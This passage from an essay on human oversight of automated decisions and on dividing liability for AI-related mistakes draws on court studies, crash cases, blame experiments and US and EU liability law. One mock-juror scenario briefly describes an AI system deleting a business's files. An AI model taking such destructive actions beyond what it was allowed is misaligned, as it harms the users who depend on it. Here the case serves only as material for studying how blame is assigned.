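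*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people, which is the opposite of a right to a human decision. Microsoft's figures are a good reason to let a patient with a puzzling illness ask for the AI's opinion. They are a much weaker reason to remove the doctor, since only the doctor can examine the patient.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

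AI can also help a person review a case. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the other side can ask the court for a default judgment and win without a contest. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County handle as many as 30,000 of these requests a year in debt cases, and spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt cases, so there is seldom anyone else to spot a mistake.

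In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before the judgment.

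The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool that reads the file and recommends whether the case meets each requirement. The tool checks that the quotes or tables it relied on appear in the file, then shows them to the reviewer. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student was given 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each.

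The tool raised average accuracy on the requirements by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Students with the tool also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They gained most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages. For example, they made 62% fewer errors on the requirement concerning the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

The tool alone would have scored about 93%, so the students added roughly one percentage point to its accuracy. That difference could be due to chance, but unlike the dermatology physicians, the students didn't make the results worse. The type of citation may explain part of the contrast between the two groups. A medical article can support advice that is wrong for a particular patient, whereas a student can check in seconds whether a quoted payment date is in the file. Students with the tool still accepted some of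 its mistakes on points that students without it got right.

The average gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. Eleven of the 204 case reviews in each group involved a defect that should have prevented the judgment. Students caught eight of these without the tool and nine with it. They improved much more on cases where the court should have reduced the award, from 11 out of 18 to 17. These numbers are too small to show much about how well the tool prevents the worst errors.

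The court might benefit more from the tool than the students did. It granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with a major defect, and its staff have neither ten minutes per case nor the checklist that both groups of students used. But court staff have more experience than the students, so they may learn less from the tool, and after several months they may start to trust it too much. The court isn't using the tool yet, but the researchers plan a year-long study there.

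The tool could protect people who never respond, whom an appeal can't help. But it can only check the file. If a debt buyer sued the woman with the car over the stranger's debt, its paperwork could meet every requirement, and neither the student nor the software would discover that it had sued the wrong person unless someone reached her and asked.

### Who signs the decision

Some institutions already use AI in appeals or arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The software analyses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

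The US Social Security Administration uses software to check people's work in disability appeals. Its Insight program reads draft decisions and flags possible errors and inconsistencies, but an administrative law judge still signs the decision.

It matters whether people or the software write the first draft. An arbitrator who starts from the software's finished draft may find it persuasive before she has read the evidence. A judge whose staff have already drafted a decision can treat the software's comments as a second check, provided the staff don't draft less carefully because of it. The losing side can see from the signature who is accountable for the decision, but not how much work the signer did. The arbitration association could test how carefully arbitrators check drafts by planting errors in some practice ones.

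### Which aims need a person

One way to test whether a review needs a human is to imagine replacing the reviewer with a machine that is just as accurate, makes different mistakes from the original software and can receive the same new evidence. If the person affected would lose nothing, the review needs only a good check, which the machine can provide.

Finding out whose debt is on the woman's credit file passes this test. She would be happy with software that compared the addresses, requested the credit bureau's records and corrected her score within an hour. Checking whether an income is below a fixed limit also passes. For tasks like these, a law that requires a human reviewer may leave people with a worse check. It would do better to require evidence that the check works, whether a person or software does it.

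Unusual facts are harder to classify. Software may correctly identify why the woman missed three payments while her father was dying. But whether the bank should excuse them depends partly on what its policy ought to be, which someone with authority over the policy has to decide. The bank could then have software apply the exception to everyone in the same position, including people who would never have thought to ask.

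Some people want a human to listen to them, however accurate the decision is. A subpostmaster whom the Post Office wrongly accused of theft may want her accusers to hear what the accusation did to her. But many loan applicants just want the loan, so an organisation can make the conversation optional. The listener also doesn't have to make the decision, as long as what they hear reaches the person or system that does.

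Answering for a decision also requires a person, but not necessarily one who looks at every case. A bank could name an executive who has to publish the system's error rate, explain it to the regulator and switch the system off if the rate gets too high. She could answer for a wrong refusal far better than a loan officer who has 72 seconds per case and had no say in which software the bank bought.

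## Who answers for a mistake that a person and a machine made together?

The woman didn't get the car loan because the bank's software counted a stranger's debt as hers and a loan officer let the refusal through. Suppose the developer never made the software compare addresses, and the bank gave the officer 72 seconds per case. The developer, the bank and the officer can each fairly say that somebody else could have prevented the mistake. Nobody may answer for it, or the officer may answer for nearly all of it because she was the last person to handle the file.

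### Too little blame, or too much for one person

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the danger that nobody answers for a mistake, which he called the responsibility gap. We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could control it and roughly predict its behavior. Matthias argued that a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody deserves the blame for what the machines do.

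This argument doesn't fit the worst cases of automated decision-making very well. Robodebt's officials had legal advice that averaging might be unlawful, and the Post Office knew about bugs in Horizon. The argument works better for a model that has learned a strange pattern despite careful testing. Even then, a bank that knows its model sometimes fails unpredictably can answer for choosing to use it.

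In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worried that the person nearest to a mistake would take the blame for it, protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right move seemed to make things worse. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type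 of sensor because of icing.

Elish partly blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be judged to have failed, even if the handover was the problem.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error that appeared when technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain.

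When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. The public can then believe that someone has answered for the harm, while the system's designers never have to explain their choices.

### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

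She could have braked or steered, but a video shows her looking down until just before the impact. Police concluded that a television programme was streaming on her phone.

Uber controlled much more of the system. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The company disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving. According to Elish, that braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the crash, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown inattentive drivers.

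Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. In its final report in November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

The legal outcomes for Uber and Vasquez were very different. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum, and in March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

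Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the work, and Uber could have learned this from decades of aviation research. The company designed a job that people predictably do badly, but only she faced criminal charges. A loan officer who has to check 400 refusals in a day has a similar job, though she is unlikely to be prosecuted for a mistake.

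### Sharing a lending desk with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how people divide responsibility within a team like the one at the bank. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants imagined a two-member team that processes loans and makes a harmful mistake. Some read that both members were people, and others that one was an AI. The scenarios didn't reveal which member had caused the mistake.

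Participants then rated the human's responsibility on a 100-point scale. In some versions they imagined themselves as that person, and in others they judged another employee.

| Mistake | Person judged | Human teammate | AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Self | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsification and irresponsible lending | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| Filing error | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
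| Irresponsible lending | Self | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| Discrimination | Self | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

Participants assigned the human more responsibility every time the teammate was an AI, even when that meant blaming themselves, though we might have expected them to use the AI as an excuse. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having little autonomy because it follows instructions and works within limits that others set. They also tested whether participants felt that AI threatened their self-worth or thought it lacked a mind, but neither explained the result.

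Nyilasy and colleagues think participants had no reason to hold the human more responsible, but there is an ordinary reason to do so, so I am less sure that it is a bias.

Employers usually expect a person who works with software to check its output, but they can expect two human colleagues to check each other. The extra points may therefore reflect the job participants imagined.

The experiments have other limits. Nobody had made a real mistake or stood to lose a job over one, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Participants also rated responsibility only within the team, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much they would have blamed the bank that set it up or the company that built the AI.

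### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

A court can't order software to pay compensation. Jurors who think the software was at fault therefore have to put its share somewhere else, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where it goes. In an experiment published in November, 199 online participants in the United States acted as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI:

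- a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice;
- a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems;
- a confidential manuscript that leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system;
- business files that an AI system deleted.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

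Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) blamed the AI for at least one. They blamed it much more often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted files, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, than for the other two accidents.

Where the AI's share went depends on how we count. Three participants gave identical first answers about the manuscript, with 10% of the fault for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers differed:

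| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | What happened to the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | The deployer took all of it |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | All three took some, in proportion to their earlier shares |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user took more than all of it |

If the deployer should take on all of the AI's share of the blame, both B and C moved blame to the wrong people, and 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) shifted some of its fault to the victim or the user. If it is fair to increase everyone's share in proportion, only C moved blame to the wrong people, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 answers (27%).

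The 73% therefore depends on a view about who should answer for an AI, which the researchers discuss but don't fully commit to. The 27% is better evidence that people single out the victim or the user, but it may include some noise, because people often change their numbers a little when asked again, and the experiment had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Real jurors also hear lawyers argue over the evidence and then deliberate together.

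These results are compatible with the lending experiments. Most of the mock jurors gave the AI no fault, and some who did blame it later moved its share to an individual. Few seem to have reasoned like the participant who gave the AI's share to "its maker" because a machine can't be held accountable.

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Percentages of fault matter because courts use them to calculate compensation. Suppose an accident costs the victim $100,000, and a jury finds the deployer 60% at fault, the user 30% and the victim 10%. Most US states reduce compensation by the victim's share, which leaves $90,000 to collect. Suppose also that the deployer is rich and the user has no money.

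Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its share, so the victim collects $60,000 from the deployer and nothing from the user, who can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full $90,000 from either defendant. The deployer pays it and is entitled to recover $30,000 from the user, but won't get it. The choice of rule therefore decides whether the victim or the other defendant bears the risk that one defendant can't pay.

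Some states compromise by dividing the missing $30,000 between the deployer and the victim in proportion to their fault, which is six to one here. A few still follow the rule of contributory negligence, which gives nothing to a victim who was even slightly at fault.

| Rule | Victim receives | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Missing share divided by fault | $85,714 | $14,286 |
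| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |

Now suppose the jurors had privately given 20 of the deployer's 60 points to the AI. If they move those points to the user, the deployer is 40% at fault, the user 50% and the victim 10%. The victim then recovers only $40,000 under proportionate liability, but still recovers $90,000 under joint and several liability. If the jurors move the 20 points to the victim instead, the victim recovers only $70,000 even under joint and several liability.

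Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, partly for this reason. They concede that this would not help when jurors shift the AI's fault only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. It can also be harsh, because a company that was 1% at fault may have to pay nearly all the damages if the others are bankrupt.

The experiment also gave little evidence that jurors would invent a small amount of fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last stage, participants learned a liability rule and saw how their percentages changed the payments. Under rules with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without one. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would owe the whole sum, and justified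 this with an assumption that wasn't in the scenario.

The rule matters less when the user works for the deployer, because employers generally have to pay for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. If the user in the example were the bank's loan officer, the bank would owe both shares, or $90,000, under either rule. This would protect the officer's savings, but she could still lose her job or reputation. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* describes a similar approach in England, where an expert group concluded that nobody can be liable as the "employer" of an AI, but that a company may be liable for employees who use AI negligently.

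### Colorado divides fault between developer and deployer

Colorado's 2026 act, which also creates the right to reconsideration, has a rule on fault in section 6-1-1707. It applies only when someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that software materially influenced. The court must then decide how much of the fault lies with developers and how much with deployers.

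Suppose a court awards $50,000 to an applicant because a bank's scoring software discriminated against her, and finds the developer 70% at fault and the bank 30%. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays $35,000 and the bank $15,000. The applicant may then receive only $15,000 if the developer goes bankrupt. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, which would let her collect the full award from either company, but it leaves in place any that existing law allows. The section also gives courts no new power to assign a share of the fault to the applicant.

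A developer is liable under the section only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a bank buys a tool for detecting fraud and uses it to set interest rates, the bank alone answers for that use. Developers might respond by writing very narrow instructions, but these wouldn't help a developer whose sales staff had advertised the wider use.

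The section in the Colorado General Assembly's act also voids any contractual promise by a developer or its customer to cover the cost of the other's discrimination. Otherwise, a powerful developer could demand this promise from every bank. Both companies may still buy insurance, and the act makes an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the software in a way the developer never intended.

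This is a sensible way to connect cost with control, but it covers few of the errors that occur in automated decisions. The woman with the stranger's debt was harmed by a mixed-up credit file, which isn't discrimination in itself, so she would need some other law to recover her losses.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove carelessness. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The directive, as corrected in May 2026, applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024).

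Several of its articles apply to mistakes that people and machines make together. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour, the doctor who checks the result misses it too, and the patient's illness gets worse. If the software was defective, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient (Article 13). Only the patient's own fault can reduce it. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

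If two manufacturers are liable for the same harm, such as one that built the software and one that supplied a faulty component, the patient can claim the full amount from either (Article 12). Neither can avoid liability through a contract or by listing every possible fault in a warning.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient's claim is plausible, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. Rules like these would have made it much easier for Britain's subpostmasters to prove their case.

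The Council of the EU's text partly answers Matthias. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so victims can be compensated even if nobody is to blame. But the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

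The directive won't help the woman with the car. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in the ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Dublin, she would have to rely on the GDPR's right to compensation or on national law.

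National governments also have to write the directive into their own laws, and many were late. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. The UK is at an earlier stage, with the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposing a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems and inviting comments until 14 January 2027.

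### Matching blame to control

Liability rules decide who pays for a mistake, but they don't ensure that the person in the loop has a job that a person can do well. In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise lawmakers who respond to a machine's weaknesses just by adding a person. These lawmakers assume that the person and the machine will each contribute their strengths, and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together.

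The three professors want lawmakers to decide what job the person has. The person might be there to correct errors, treat people with dignity, slow a process down or take responsibility, and each job needs different conditions. A person needs time and evidence to correct errors but can be made to take responsibility without either, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. The professors would therefore regulate the person and the machine as one system. In Tempe, that would have meant examining whether one driver could stay alert for a whole shift, as well as testing the software and the driver separately.

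Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact way to describe what the person can change. They treat the person as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can pause to consult. A question to the person counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and being able to stop the process doesn't count.

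This gives three main arrangements, which might look like this at the bank:

| Arrangement | Real questions | What the loan officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Lets the refusal go out or stops it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Sees the software's findings and decides whether to lend |
| Involved interaction | Several | Answers questions about the debt and the applicant's income while the software recalculates |

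The test exposes sham involvement. If an officer answers ten questions but every set of answers leads to the same refusal, she is still only monitoring. She could fairly be held responsible for failing to stop an obviously wrong letter, but not for failing to approve the loan, because she had no power to approve it.

This approach has limits. The safety driver in Tempe had a great deal of power in theory, since she could take over the car at any moment, but she had no realistic chance of staying alert. Chiodo and colleagues cover this problem in a separate list of ways that human involvement fails, which includes too little time to react, incomplete information and fatigue. They also acknowledge that people don't behave like oracles. Answering 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to choosing once from a list of 1,048,576 options, but a person can realistically do only the first.

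More human involvement can also make responsibility harder to trace. If an officer and a program pass a case back and forth eight times, the record may explain the result better than a single score would, but it may be unclear which exchange caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable. A bank could reduce the problem by recording each answer and what the screen showed at the time. If the officer confirmed that the debt was the applicant's while the screen showed a stranger's address, she made a mistake, but if the screen showed no address, whoever designed the screen is at fault.

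### When everyone bears only a share

Dividing responsibility, even carefully, can discourage people from preventing errors. Suppose a developer could prevent $100,000 of expected losses by spending $40,000 on better name matching. If it must pay 30% of any losses whatever precautions it takes, the improvement saves it only $30,000, so it won't make it. The bank bears the other 70% but can't rewrite the software. The losses therefore continue, even though preventing them would leave the developer and the bank $60,000 better off between them.

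The bank could offer the developer $20,000 towards the cost, which would leave both of them better off. That works only if the bank knows about the fault, and the developer has little reason to mention it.

Making the shares depend on fault is a better solution. If the bank has taken every reasonable precaution, a court should give it no share of the fault. The careless developer would face the full $100,000, which makes spending $40,000 clearly worthwhile. As long as each company expects the other to be careful, neither can count on sharing the cost of its own carelessness. But this depends on whether victims sue and whether courts can recognise poor precautions. Many people who are wrongly refused never learn why, so a company may expect to pay for only a small fraction of the harm it causes.

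People may also feel less responsible when they have less control. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they didn't hold the developer any more responsible. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference.

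This doesn't show that feeling less responsible makes people careless. Participants with one option chose better in the earlier emergencies because the AI had left them only the correct action. The experiment also used no real drone, and the AI never removed the right option by mistake. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer people meaningless choices just to keep them feeling responsible, which would put those people in a moral crumple zone they had helped to build.

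Putting all the responsibility on one party also causes problems. If the bank always pays, the developer has less reason to fix its software. If the loan officer always takes the blame, she may start approving doubtful loans or refusing to override anything, depending on which mistake her manager punishes, and the name matching won't improve. It would be better to give each of them a specific duty that the others can't perform: the developer tests whether the software confuses people with similar names, the bank sets a caseload that leaves time to check, and the officer investigates mismatches that she can see. A court or regulator can then ask who failed to do their part, without first deciding what percentage of the mistake to attribute to the machine.
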